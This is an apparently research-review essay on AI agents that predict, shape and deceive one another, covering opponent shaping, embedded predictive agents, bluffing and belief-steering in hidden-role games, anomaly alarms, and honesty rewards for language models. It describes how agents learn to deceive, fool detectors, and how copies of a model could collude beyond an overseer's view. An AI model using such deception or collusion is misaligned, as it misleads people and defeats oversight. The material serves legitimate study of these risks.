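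These experiments used one small model and games with two moves, so they don't show how well a stronger model could shape others through conversation. This kind of steering is a risk only for systems that keep learning from their interactions, so a model whose weights stay fixed is safe from it. Piche and colleagues' robustness tests don't address this risk, because their Advantage Alignment agents had stopped learning before anyone tried to exploit them.

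People keep learning, and they may be easier to steer than another AI. *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* describes a 2020 experiment by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, who trained a neural network to imitate how people learn in simple choice tasks. They then trained a second agent to steer the network, and its strategies also worked on real people. According to the post, the agent sometimes gave up rewards to hide what it was doing. The tasks involved little more than choosing buttons, but the agent could practise on the network any number of times before it was used on people.

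## Agents that predict themselves along with others

In the shaping experiments, one agent predicted and the other only adapted. If both predict, they face a regress, because what I predict you will do depends on what you predict I will do, which depends on what you think I predict, and so on. LOLA avoids the regress only by treating every co-player as naive. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a theoretical paper by Google researchers from November 2025, analyzes how agents' beliefs about one another could all become accurate together. Its agents also predict their own actions, which can lead them to cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

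### The grain of truth

A Bayesian player lists the strategies its co-player might be using and weights each by how likely it seems. After each of the co-player's moves, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the strategy gave to that move, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It plays the best response to the weighted average of the strategies. Suppose it gives equal weight to a co-player that always cooperates and one that tosses a coin to choose each move. After the co-player cooperates three times, the weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the player is 89 per cent sure that it faces the cooperator.

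In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players come to behave almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players must see every move and know their own payoffs. Their beliefs must also contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some probability, however small, to what the other players will actually do. Their predictions then converge on the truth, and players who best respond to accurate predictions are close to a Nash equilibrium. Each hypothesis is a complete strategy, including how the co-player learns, so the co-player's learning doesn't make the problem harder.

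The difficulty is in drawing up the list. In matching pennies, for example, each player might believe that the other either always plays heads or always plays tails. If both open with heads, the player who wants to match stays with heads, while the other switches to tails. A constant player would never switch, so the matcher has now ruled out both strategies on its list.

Adding "plays the opposite of my last move" to the list repairs the matcher's predictions. The matcher's best response is then to alternate its moves, but alternation is not on the other player's list. Adding it there changes that player's best response, and so on. The players need lists that already contain the best responses to those same lists. Results by John Nachbar and others show that this is hard to achieve when players consider a wide range of strategies.

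### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Considering every environment that a program could generate does not solve the problem. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, considers all of these environments, halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description, and plans for the highest expected reward. But no program can carry out AIXI's calculations, so the environments it considers do not include any that contain a second AIXI.

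In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues avoided this problem with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle to check whether some program's probability of outputting 1 is above a given number, even if that program uses the same oracle.

Self-prediction can lead to contradiction if the oracle making the prediction must give a fixed answer. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer is wrong. The solution is to let the oracle answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the number in the question. If it tosses a coin, the program outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction. Matching pennies has a Nash equilibrium for much the same reason, since neither player can exploit an opponent who chooses heads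 half the time.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) applies the device to Bayesian agents that consider every environment a program with access to the oracle could produce. Such a program can also work out the agents' best policy, so these environments include ones that contain other equally powerful agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) improves the proofs and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

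The Google team extended reflective oracles to agents that include themselves in what they predict. They also devised an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, a single predictor that takes a weighted average over all programs of a certain kind. Those programs can query its predictions. A program can check, for example, whether the predicted probability that the next bit will be 1, given the history so far, is above *p*. With ten queries, each halving the remaining range, it can find the probability to within a thousandth.

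The forecasts and the programs' behaviour depend on each other. The team proved that a predictor satisfying both dependencies always exists. An agent that consults this predictor does not have to simulate other agents simulating it, because the forecast already accounts for everyone else's use of the same predictor.

The two devices have different drawbacks. A reflective oracle has to assign outputs to programs that run forever without producing any, and it may do so arbitrarily. The Reflective Universal Inductor leaves out the probability of such programs instead. But it limits how many queries an agent can make before each action, so agents can only plan a finite number of steps ahead. It also requires all agents to start from the same weights.

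### One's own choice as evidence

Kalai and Lehrer's players have beliefs only about others. The Google team's "embedded Bayesian agents" have beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes how the agent itself and everything around it behave. An agent's own action is therefore evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what other agents will do.

Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows one set of beliefs the agent might hold about how the round will go.

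| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 40% | 10% |
| **Agent defects** | 10% | 40% |

Overall, the agent gives the twin an even chance of cooperating. To evaluate cooperation, it uses only the first row, where the twin cooperates four times in five, and expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points. To evaluate defection, it uses only the second row and expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 points, which is less, so it cooperates.

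Cooperating can be the better choice even if the twin isn't an exact copy of the agent. Let *q* be the probability that the twin acts as the agent does, whichever move the agent makes. On average, cooperating earns 3*q* and defecting earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so cooperating is at least as good if *q* is 5/7 (about 71 per cent) or more.

The paper measures such links by comparing the probability of a universe, *w*(λ), with what it would be if the agent's policy π and its environment ν were unrelated:

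S(λ) = log [*w*(λ) / (*w*(π) *w*(ν))]

In the table, each move has an overall probability of one half, so two unrelated agents would land in each cell a quarter of the time. Mutual cooperation has a similarity of log₂(0.4/0.25) ≈ 0.68 bits, and the average over all four cells, weighted by their probabilities, is about 0.28 bits. If the similarity is zero in every cell, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian player and defects. The theory therefore differs from its single-agent counterpart in that the agent's beliefs link itself to others.

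These links could arise because two agents come from the same base model or have found similar solutions to similar problems. A preference for simple explanations also favours such links, since describing two copies takes roughly half as many bits as describing two different agents of similar complexity. The team proved that weighting universes by simplicity, as AIXI weights environments, always creates some link between an agent's policy and its surroundings.

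Agents can also discover that they are copies of each other. In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play repeated rounds but care only about the current one. Each starts with some probability that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes the other's strategy was drawn independently from a list. Each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore gains 1 point against a copy and loses 1 against an independent player. The agents start by defecting. Because they are identical, their moves always match, and each match raises their estimate of the probability that they are copies.

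If the starting probability is 10 per cent, the agents switch to cooperation once fewer than one in nine of the independent strategies would have defected in every round so far. If half of the strategies still defecting would stop after each round, the agents cooperate from the fifth round on. But if constant defection alone makes up at least a ninth of the list by weight, they never cooperate. The same agents in the same game can therefore end up cooperating or defecting, depending on their starting beliefs.

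### Embedded equilibria

The paper defines two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In the *subjective embedded equilibrium*, which Weis and colleagues also use, each agent treats its own actions as evidence and plays its best response according to its beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens.

Suppose both twins are certain to cooperate. Each still needs a belief about what would happen if it defected, even though it gives defecting a probability of zero. The team derives this belief as a limit. They start from beliefs that give mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε, then shrink ε towards zero. At every step, the agent expects its twin to defect if it does, so it expects to earn 1 from defecting and 3 from cooperating. If they had instead given ε to the case where the agent defects alone, the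 observed behaviour would be the same in the limit, but the agent would expect to earn 5 from defecting, so cooperation depends on which belief the agent holds about an action it never takes.

In an *embedded equilibrium*, agents share one belief about how their policies are related, instead of each choosing its own. This belief might come from a designer who has made them copies of one another. The agents also know one another's actual policies.

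| Equilibrium | What an agent expects of others if it changes its own action | Can twins cooperate in a single round? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | They act as before | No |
| Subjective embedded | Whatever its own beliefs imply, as long as events never contradict them | Yes |
| Embedded | Whatever the shared account of their similarity implies | Yes |

Mutual defection remains possible because every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium under an account that treats the agents as unrelated, and every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one.

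The main convergence theorem concerns an infinitely repeated game in which all agents see every move and know their own payoffs. It also requires each agent's beliefs to contain a grain of truth about the actual universe, which includes the agent itself. These beliefs must give every possible history a nonzero probability, so that every action has a predicted result. Each agent must also play an exact best response.

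Then, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which the agents are, with probability above 1 − ε, in a subjective embedded equilibrium of the remaining game, except that their beliefs may still be off by up to ε. If the agents also share beliefs, their behaviour comes within ε of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee becomes much weaker when agents have to learn their rewards from experience. An agent that believes any departure from its current policy would be disastrous will never depart from it, and so will never find out that the belief is wrong. The paper calls such beliefs dogmatic and proves that, in this more general setting, suitable beliefs can make any set of deterministic policies a subjective embedded equilibrium, so we can't infer how agents behave just from knowing that they have reached one.

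Known payoffs rule out some of these cases. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no belief can justify cooperating with an agent that is certain to defect, because cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns at least 1. But an agent deployed in the world would seldom know all its payoffs in advance.

The usual remedy is exploration, in which an agent sometimes tries actions that look inferior. But random exploration can be dangerous, and treating actions as evidence may make dogmatic beliefs worse, because an embedded agent might take any departure from its policy as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. The team also constructed a case in which an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead never reaches its best response, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth.

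No computer could run these agents exactly. The researchers expect that any practical approximation, such as a neural network, would probably lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how much of the theory would survive. (Predictive Policy Improvement, whose network also predicts its agent's own moves, is a small-scale approximation.)

All the agents must also consult the same oracle. The researchers call the result "precomputed consistency" because the oracle's answers already fit together before the agents meet. Sharing an oracle is a large assumption for agents from rival developers. The paper leaves open whether a given set of starting weights allows only one Reflective Universal Inductor. If it allows several, agents that used different ones could each have a consistent view of the world and still mispredict one another.

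### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would reject the argument for cooperating with a twin. The agents choose separately, so one agent's choice has no effect on the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the twin does. On this view, an agent's cooperation is evidence that its twin cooperates too, but the agent should choose actions only for their effects.

The Google team reply that causal reasoning suits an agent that acts on a system from outside, but an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe it is predicting. If the agent treated its choice as an outside intervention, it would throw away evidence and predict less accurately, and two copies would get 1 point each instead of 3.

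A causal decision theorist can still agree that twins nearly always act alike, and predict that they will, while denying that this is a reason to cooperate. The disagreement is over what should count in favour of an action, so better prediction alone cannot resolve it. The paper's claim to avoid obscure assumptions is stronger against functional decision theory, another rival. Under that theory, an agent must consider what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output, and nobody has yet defined this precisely for a procedure whose output is already fixed. Embedded agents need only ordinary uncertainty about which policy they are running.

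Another question is which kind of reasoning AI systems will learn in training. The team point out that evidential reasoning requires conditional probabilities, such as the probability of an outcome given an action, and that foundation models estimate these. But to reason evidentially, the models must also use these probabilities when they choose. Ordinary reinforcement learning made Piche and colleagues' models greedy even against copies of themselves. The algorithm rewarded each move by its result against whatever the copy happened to do, and did nothing to make a model expect its copy to change with it.

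A causal agent can reach the same cooperation by mistake. In another of the paper's examples, an ordinary Bayesian player considers the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. This hypothesis keeps predicting correctly against an identical player, so the player may come to cooperate because it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other's. An observer could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by their moves.

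### Reading code and measuring similarity

Other approaches secure cooperation by making each agent's behaviour depend on what it can see of the other. In program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player gets at most 1. Both players submitting this program is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. A causal reasoner can accept it because changing one's own program causes the other program to act differently.

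Requiring identical code is fragile, since one extra space would end cooperation. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison with a search for a proof that the other program will cooperate. This tolerates differences in how the programs are written, but it still requires full access to the other's code, which rival developers would be reluctant to give.

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues let players observe only a number that measures how different they are. Each player chooses a threshold and decides what to do if the difference is above it and what to do otherwise. The natural policy is to cooperate with similar players and defect against the rest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if either player ends up taking the action it chose for dissimilar opponents, the result is a Nash equilibrium of the original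 game. In a single prisoner's dilemma that means mutual defection, so any cooperation must come from recognizing similarity.

Cooperating can still be the best choice when the measurement is noisy. Suppose the measurement never misjudges a cooperator but identifies a would-be defector with probability *d*, in which case the other player defects too. Defecting then earns *d* + 5(1 − *d*) points on average, which is no more than the 3 points from cooperating if *d* is at least one half.

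*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which finds that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate, gives a related theory. The theory assumes that when one player changes its strategy, each co-player makes the same change with probability *b*. For two cooperating players, the arithmetic is the same as for the noisy measurement, so cooperation is stable if *b* is at least one half. This threshold is lower than the 5/7 in the twin example because a cooperator here is sure that the other player will cooperate, and is uncertain only about whether the other would also defect if it did.

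High similarity also limits how bad an equilibrium can be. A player could always switch to another strategy, and its co-player would do the same with probability *b*. If *b* is 0.9, the prisoner's dilemma payoffs therefore guarantee each player at least 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 points in any such equilibrium. But the guarantee depends on everyone switching together. If there are ten co-players and each follows independently with probability 0.9, all ten follow only 35 per cent of the time.

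Similarity does not always lead to a stable outcome either. The paper describes a symmetric two-player game with no equilibrium of this kind for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1. Agents that are similar but not identical may therefore have no such equilibrium, even in games where complete strangers and exact copies would both have one.

Unlike all of these, embedded agents infer similarity from behaviour, without needing access to code or a score. This makes the approach more widely applicable, but the evidence is also easier to fake.

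### Can accurate predictors be deceived?

Once beliefs have converged, each agent assigns the right probabilities to its co-players' observable actions. This does not rule out deception, because an agent can betray its co-players before beliefs converge.

Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent sure that its co-player always cooperates. It gives the remaining 0.1 per cent to a strategy that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects from then on. Both hypotheses predict the same moves for the first 99 rounds, so nothing the agent sees in those rounds changes their weights. In round 100, the agent is still 99.9 per cent sure, and it cooperates and gets 0. A co-player could also wait to defect until a round with much higher stakes. If it cooperated earlier so that the agent would trust it, this would be deception under Ward and colleagues' definition.

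The theory limits how often this can happen. An agent's total prediction error, measured in bits, is on average at most log₂(1/*w*), where *w* is the starting weight of the true hypothesis. For a weight of one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits. If the true hypothesis is also deterministic, events that the agent thought less likely than not can occur in at most nine rounds. But the theory doesn't limit when these surprises happen or how much harm each one does, so even a single betrayal may do serious harm.

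An impostor could exploit the reasoning about copies in the same way. In the repeated example, the agents defected for four rounds, concluded that they were probably copies, and switched to cooperation. An impostor that always defected would also look like a copy after four rounds, and it would collect the top payoff in round five, when the other agent cooperated. This would work only once, because a single mismatched move shows that the impostor is not an exact copy.

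All this assumes that the agent has considered the betrayer's strategy. If a strategy starts with zero weight, its weight stays at zero whatever happens, and the limit on surprises no longer applies. A neural network has no explicit list of hypotheses, but one trained on games without late betrayals could in effect give them almost no weight. A deceiver would therefore do best with a strategy that its victim has never considered.

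An agent with accurate probabilities can also be bluffed. In Ward and colleagues' war game, the attacker stays away even if it knows how many defenders are weak. If it never attacks a defender that holds its position, it could even go on wrongly believing that all such defenders are strong, because it would see nothing to contradict this.

Cooperation between copies may harm other people, since the same reasoning that leads twins to cooperate could help copies of one model collude. A human overseer who has seen a model only under supervision is in a similar position to the attacker. The overseer may predict the model's supervised behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what it would do unsupervised.

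## Models of another agent's beliefs, used to deceive and to detect deception

The embedded agents can predict one another without limit only because they consult an oracle that no computer could run. Practical agents have to stop at some depth of prediction. If one agent predicts its co-player's moves, and the co-player predicts those predictions, the co-player can plant false beliefs that the first agent cannot recognize. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, simulated this imbalance in two games and tested a defence that works even if the victim never understands how it is being deceived.

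### Depth of modelling

| Depth | What the agent assumes about its co-player |
|---|---|
| −1 | Nothing, since it treats the co-player as part of the environment |
| 0 | The co-player has depth −1 and follows some simple rule |
| 1 | The co-player has depth 0 and is trying to work out the agent's rule |
| 2 | The co-player has depth 1 and may be trying to mislead the agent |

The count starts at −1, so depth 0 is the same as level 1 in the recursive reasoning described at the start. An agent considers only co-players one step below it. It cannot consider a deeper co-player, because it would have to model an agent that already contains a complete model of the first.

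The simulated agents reason with explicit probabilities and plan ahead, and no neural network is trained. The results therefore show what good reasoning at each depth leads to, but not whether training would produce that reasoning.

### Posing as a random player

The repeated ultimatum game has twelve rounds. In each, a sender offers a receiver a share of a fixed sum, in steps of a tenth, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. A depth-0 receiver believes it faces one of three simple senders. One makes random offers. The other two start near zero and raise their offers after a refusal, but one wants to keep at least a tenth of the sum and the other at least half. The receiver benefits from refusing low offers from these two. Refusing a random sender doesn't improve its later offers, so the receiver should accept anything that sender offers.

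A depth-1 sender exploits this by posing as the random sender. It opens with a generous offer, which the other two types of sender would almost never make. Suppose a random sender opens with half the sum once in eleven games, and each of the other types does so once in 200. A receiver that first thought all three equally likely is now 90 per cent sure that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. In the simulations, the sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

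The generous opening costs the sender money, so a sender that ignored the receiver's beliefs would have no reason to make it. But a sender trained with single-agent methods might still learn the trick by trial and error, given enough games against this one receiver.

### Bluffing about the payoffs

In the zero-sum game, one player chooses a row and the other a column, and whatever one wins the other loses. They play one of two versions, chosen at random at the start, for twelve rounds. The row player may know which version it is, but the column player never does. Neither sees any payoffs until the end, so the column player can only draw inferences from the row player's moves. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

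| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, top row** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, bottom row** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Game 2, top row** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game 2, bottom row** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the players are in game 1. An informed row player at depth −1 assumes that the column player chooses at random. The top row then averages 2 points and the bottom row two thirds of a point, so the row player chooses top. In game 2 it would choose bottom. A depth-0 column player knows this, so when it sees top played, it concludes that it is in game 1 and chooses the middle column, where neither player loses anything.

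A depth-1 row player opens with the bottom row instead. The column player concludes that it is in game 2 and chooses left, which would be safe there but loses it 4 points in game 1. The row player finished about 7 points a round ahead on average.

The bluff fails against a depth-2 column player, which expects it. When the row player picks the bottom row, this column player infers that they are in game 1 and chooses right, so the row player loses 2 points a round. The row player cannot model a column player that recognizes the bluff, so it attributes the losses to random variation in the column player's choices and keeps bluffing.

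### An alarm for the unexplained

Ordinary Bayesian updating only compares the possible co-players on an agent's list with one another, so it cannot detect when all of them fit badly. The random sender is an especially good disguise because it is as likely to produce a long run of low offers as any other sequence of the same length.

Tossing a coin shows how to catch the disguise. Twelve heads in a row are exactly as likely as any other particular sequence of twelve tosses. But 924 of the 4,096 possible sequences contain six heads, and only one contains twelve, so twelve heads are a good reason to suspect the coin. Alon and colleagues give their agents a test of this kind:

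1. For each co-player it can model, the agent simulates many versions of the game so far.
2. It checks whether the real co-player's moves look typical of the simulated ones. If moves don't depend on what happened earlier, it compares how often each occurs. Otherwise it compresses the sequences with gzip, a common file-compression program. A run of identical offers compresses far more than random offers do.
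3. It checks whether its own total reward falls within the usual range of the simulated totals.
4. It permanently rules out any co-player that fails either check.
5. If none are left, it stops acting on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game this is a grim trigger, so it refuses all further offers. In the zero-sum game it chooses the row whose worst result is least bad.

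In the ultimatum game, one version of the alarm cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. The sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and pay roughly what a random sender would have paid. Much of the effect came from deterrence, because the sender can simulate the receiver, including its alarm, and so knows that setting off the alarm will end its income. The sender that wanted to keep half the sum behaved this way only when the alarm was lenient.

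In the zero-sum game, Alon and colleagues gave the alarm to the depth-1 row player that had been losing 2 points a round. With it, the player detected that the column player was choosing the right-hand column far too often for a depth-0 player, and switched to the top row, which can never lose in game 1. The column player's best reply was then the middle column, and both got 0. An honest row player would also choose the top row, so the alarm ended the row player's bluff too.

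### False alarms and deceivers that know the test

A strict alarm also goes off against senders that really are random, and Alon and colleagues compare such oversensitivity to paranoia. The receiver then refuses offers worth half the sum on average and gains nothing, because a random sender doesn't respond to refusals. They tried 25 combinations of strictness for the two checks and found none that was best against every sender. Against the deceiver that wanted to keep only a tenth, some combinations cost the receiver more than half of what it would have earned with no alarm.

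An innocent mistake can also trigger the alarm, as can a co-player that is unusually generous or simpler than the agent expects. With a grim trigger, the agent then punishes the co-player permanently. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, which would allow milder responses.

A deceiver that knows the test is a harder problem, because it can work out exactly what would set off the alarm and stop just short. The alarm then leads it to hide its deception better. The check on rewards limits the damage, since a deceiver that passes must leave its victim with about as much as the victim expected, but the deceiver could still gain by betraying its victim in the last round. The alarm would also be useless in Ward and colleagues' shutdown game, where the overseer has no anomaly to notice.

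### Learning to steer beliefs

Agents can also learn during training to manipulate beliefs. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) adapts the idea behind LOLA, but the agent predicts how its actions will change its co-players' beliefs instead of their network weights. It estimates the probability each observer assigns to the agent having a particular hidden role, and updates the estimate by Bayes' rule after each action. Training favours actions that lead, a few steps later, to beliefs that have tended to come with high reward.

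Sane and colleagues tested the method in Avalon, a game in which two secret spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. Spies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning won 34 per cent of games. Those trained with an older method, which adds a reward for concealing the spy's role at every step, won 24 per cent. The new method has no such reward, and its best version, which estimated each observer's beliefs separately, won 56 per cent. Sane and colleagues think constant concealment looks artificially cautious and gives the spies away. But the older method's results vary a lot between runs, so it may not really be worse than ordinary training. The advantage of the best version is clearer. A reward for doing well in the game was enough to produce deception, as it was for the negotiating agent that learned to deceive through self-play.

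Existing language models sometimes aim their bluffs at particular opponents without further training. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), Claude models played sessions of 100 poker hands. The models bluffed in every condition, but only those that could keep notes between hands bluffed because they predicted that a particular opponent would fold. They did so in 18 per cent of hands if they also had strategy advice and in 12 per cent if they didn't. The difference between models with and without notes may partly reflect the method, since the notes were the main evidence of what a model thought about its opponents. The notes described opponents correctly only 55 per cent of the time, which is not reliably better than chance.

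### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A model of the listener can also serve honesty. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, describe each situation as a short list of statements that are either true or false. A language model reads the conversation and estimates which of them the listener believes. They define belief misalignment as

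M = (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁) / n

Here φ is the truth, b₀ is what the listener believes before the speaker's first message, and bₙ is what the listener believes after the speaker's *n*th and last message. With yes-or-no beliefs, each pair of double bars counts the listener's false beliefs. If a buyer starts with two false beliefs and has none after three messages, M is −2/3. If the buyer instead ends up with four, M is +2/3.

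In each of the four tasks, the speaker may have a reason to mislead. A seller wants a buyer to visit a house, a nutritionist wants a patient to adopt healthier habits, and a charity worker wants a donor to give up some of a $2 bonus. In the fourth task, two negotiators divide books, hats and balls, neither knowing how much the other values them. Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of the dialogues.

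| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Change in the listener's errors | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Any change in the listener's beliefs | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Messages that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Messages that a judge model calls false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A judge model's score from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

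The measures based on the listener's beliefs did better than those based on the speaker's words. With 60 dialogues, the gap between the top two measures could easily be due to chance. Deceptive regret counts the honest correction of a mistake as deception.

Standard safety training did not reliably make speakers honest. In the house task, where scores run from 0 to 1, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.20 before instruction tuning and 0.67 after. Telling the tuned model to be honest did not help.

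Abdulhai and colleagues then included the measure in the reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house task with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It scored 0.11 on the measure, 77.6 per cent lower than the ordinary instruction-tuned version, which scored 0.49. Its task score was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53. Some loss is to be expected, since an honest seller will put off buyers whom the house doesn't suit. A model given supervised training on a filtered set of dialogues scored 0.25 on the measure, with almost no loss in task score.

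The percentage is hard to interpret because the scores are rescaled. Before rescaling, values in the house task mostly lie between −1 and 0.5. If the rescaling is linear, a conversation that changes nothing scores about 0.67, so the instruction-tuned seller was already leaving buyers better informed than before they talked. Training would then have made the seller much more informative, which is a real gain, but it would not mean that the seller told three quarters fewer lies.

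The buyer did not learn, so this was effectively single-agent training. The same was true when Piche and colleagues' agent learned to lie to a trusting model. The reward explains why one agent became more honest and the other less honest.

### When the model of the listener is wrong

Belief misalignment depends on the listener. A sceptical listener who ignores a lie keeps the same beliefs, so the liar gets no penalty. A listener who reads too much into small cues makes an honest speaker look deceptive. Abdulhai and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming a reasonable listener who generally takes statements to be true, but real users include both sceptics and people who read too much into small cues.

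A statement about one fact can also change a listener's beliefs about others. A buyer who hears, truthfully, that a house has many bathrooms may wrongly conclude that it has many bedrooms. If a small house has many bedrooms, the lie that it is big could make the buyer's beliefs about the bedrooms more accurate. The tasks leave out such cases because they treat each fact as independent.

An example that Abdulhai and colleagues give to support the measure shows two further weaknesses. A charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen but never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. The donor wrongly believes throughout that it has. Letting someone keep a false belief adds nothing to the score, because the formula counts only changes in belief. The score of 0.25 comes from two new errors in the donor's estimated beliefs, one of which is that no kitchen is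 planned. A donor could hardly have concluded that from this conversation, so the model that estimated the beliefs was probably mistaken.

Errors like this matter more once the measure is part of the reward, because training will exploit them. A speaker could learn to say things that make the estimated beliefs look accurate whether or not the listener's real beliefs are. This would deceive both the estimating model and the developers. Human ratings of the trained model's conversations would be the obvious way to check for this, but Abdulhai and colleagues report none.

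A wrong model also hurts the deceiver. Sane and colleagues prove that if each step's error is at most ε, the error in an observer's estimated beliefs can grow to 2*k*ε after *k* steps. In a visually complex game, their agents won 21 per cent of the time when looking three steps ahead but 7 per cent when looking five ahead, though the results varied widely.

### Equal depth

When both players reason equally well, bluffing gains the informed player less but does not disappear. Suppose the zero-sum game is long, both players can reason without limit, and the column player knows the row player is informed. The row player's best strategy is to pick the honest row with probability three quarters and the other row otherwise, then repeat that choice every round. The column player is then rightly 75 per cent sure which game it is in. It loses an average of 1 point a round whether it chooses the safe-looking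 column or the right one, compared with about 3.5 for a depth-0 column player facing the depth-1 bluffer.

Detecting deception is hard because a deceiver needs to be only one step ahead of the detector. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to infer what each Avalon player wants others to believe, and why. On 25 new games, it identified deceivers better than GPT-5.6 Sol and two other leading models, and matched Claude Opus 5.5. But language models wrote the dialogue for both those games and the training data. For 20 games between people, Saad and colleagues report only that the trained detectors beat the untrained model. The detector also learned from a fixed set of games, so no deceiver adapted to evade it during training.

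Training agents against one another could keep them reasoning about each other at roughly equal depth, since each improvement in deceiving gives the others a reason to improve at detecting deception. People would not keep pace, because they mostly reason only one or two steps about what others think, according to behavioural models cited by Saad and colleagues. Agents could therefore become hard for one another to fool while getting better at fooling people. An alarm or a penalty for misleading beliefs would protect people better than a contest over who reasons more deeply, because neither requires the person to reason as deeply as the agent.

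## Language models trained to win hidden-role and bidding games

In hidden-role games such as Avalon, training a language model to win rewards it for deceiving others when it is in the hidden minority and for exposing deception when it is in the majority. Researchers can therefore use these games to compare how easily a model learns each skill. Bidding for a contract can also reward lying, but the lies harm a customer rather than other players.

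### One learner among frozen players

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on three hidden-role games and kept three others for testing. Their main model has four billion parameters.

In Werewolves, two werewolves kill a player each night, and the survivors vote to execute a suspect each day. One of the four villagers, the Seer, learns each night whether a chosen player is a werewolf. In Undercover, four players share a secret word and two others hold a related one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner". Everyone describes their word without naming it. In Insider, the players find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, then try to identify the player who knew it from the start. The test games were Spyfall, Chameleon and Resistance, which is closely related to Avalon.

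The model first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. It then trained with reinforcement learning in one seat, with frozen copies of the imitation-trained model as teammates and Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, playing the other side. For each update, the researchers dealt 36 sets of roles and played each one eight times. Like Piche and colleagues, they compared results only among games with the same deal. Because no other player was learning, this was in effect single-agent training.

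After 180 updates, the model's win rate against Gemma had risen from 57 to 81 per cent in the practised games and from 40 to 54 per cent in the test games. The test-game result is inflated because the researchers reported the main run at the point where it did best on those games. A repeat of the same training scored 38 per cent on the test games after 180 updates, and ten runs with smaller batches averaged 46 per cent after 240.

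He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one learning policy on both sides. It kept pace for the first 40 updates but collapsed near the 90th, when the model began producing text until it reached the length limit. This was the only version in which deceivers and detectors learned against each other, so the experiments don't show which equilibrium they would reach.

### Detection carried over to a new opponent

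The table shows the percentage of games won by each side, pooled over all six games. Qwen3.8-27B never appeared in training.

| Side and opponent | Before training | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority against Gemma | 26.1 | 44.4 | 61.1 | 66.4 |
| Majority against Qwen3.8 | 30.8 | 40.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Hidden side against Gemma | 45.8 | 51.9 | 74.4 | 63.9 |
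| Hidden side against Qwen3.8 | 26.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 35.6 |

Over the first 180 updates, the hidden side gained more than the majority against Gemma. Against Qwen3.8, the hidden side gained nothing, while the majority gained 16 points. Each figure is based on 360 games, which might miss a gain of a few points but would reveal a gain of 22. The hidden players seem to have learned how to fool Gemma specifically.

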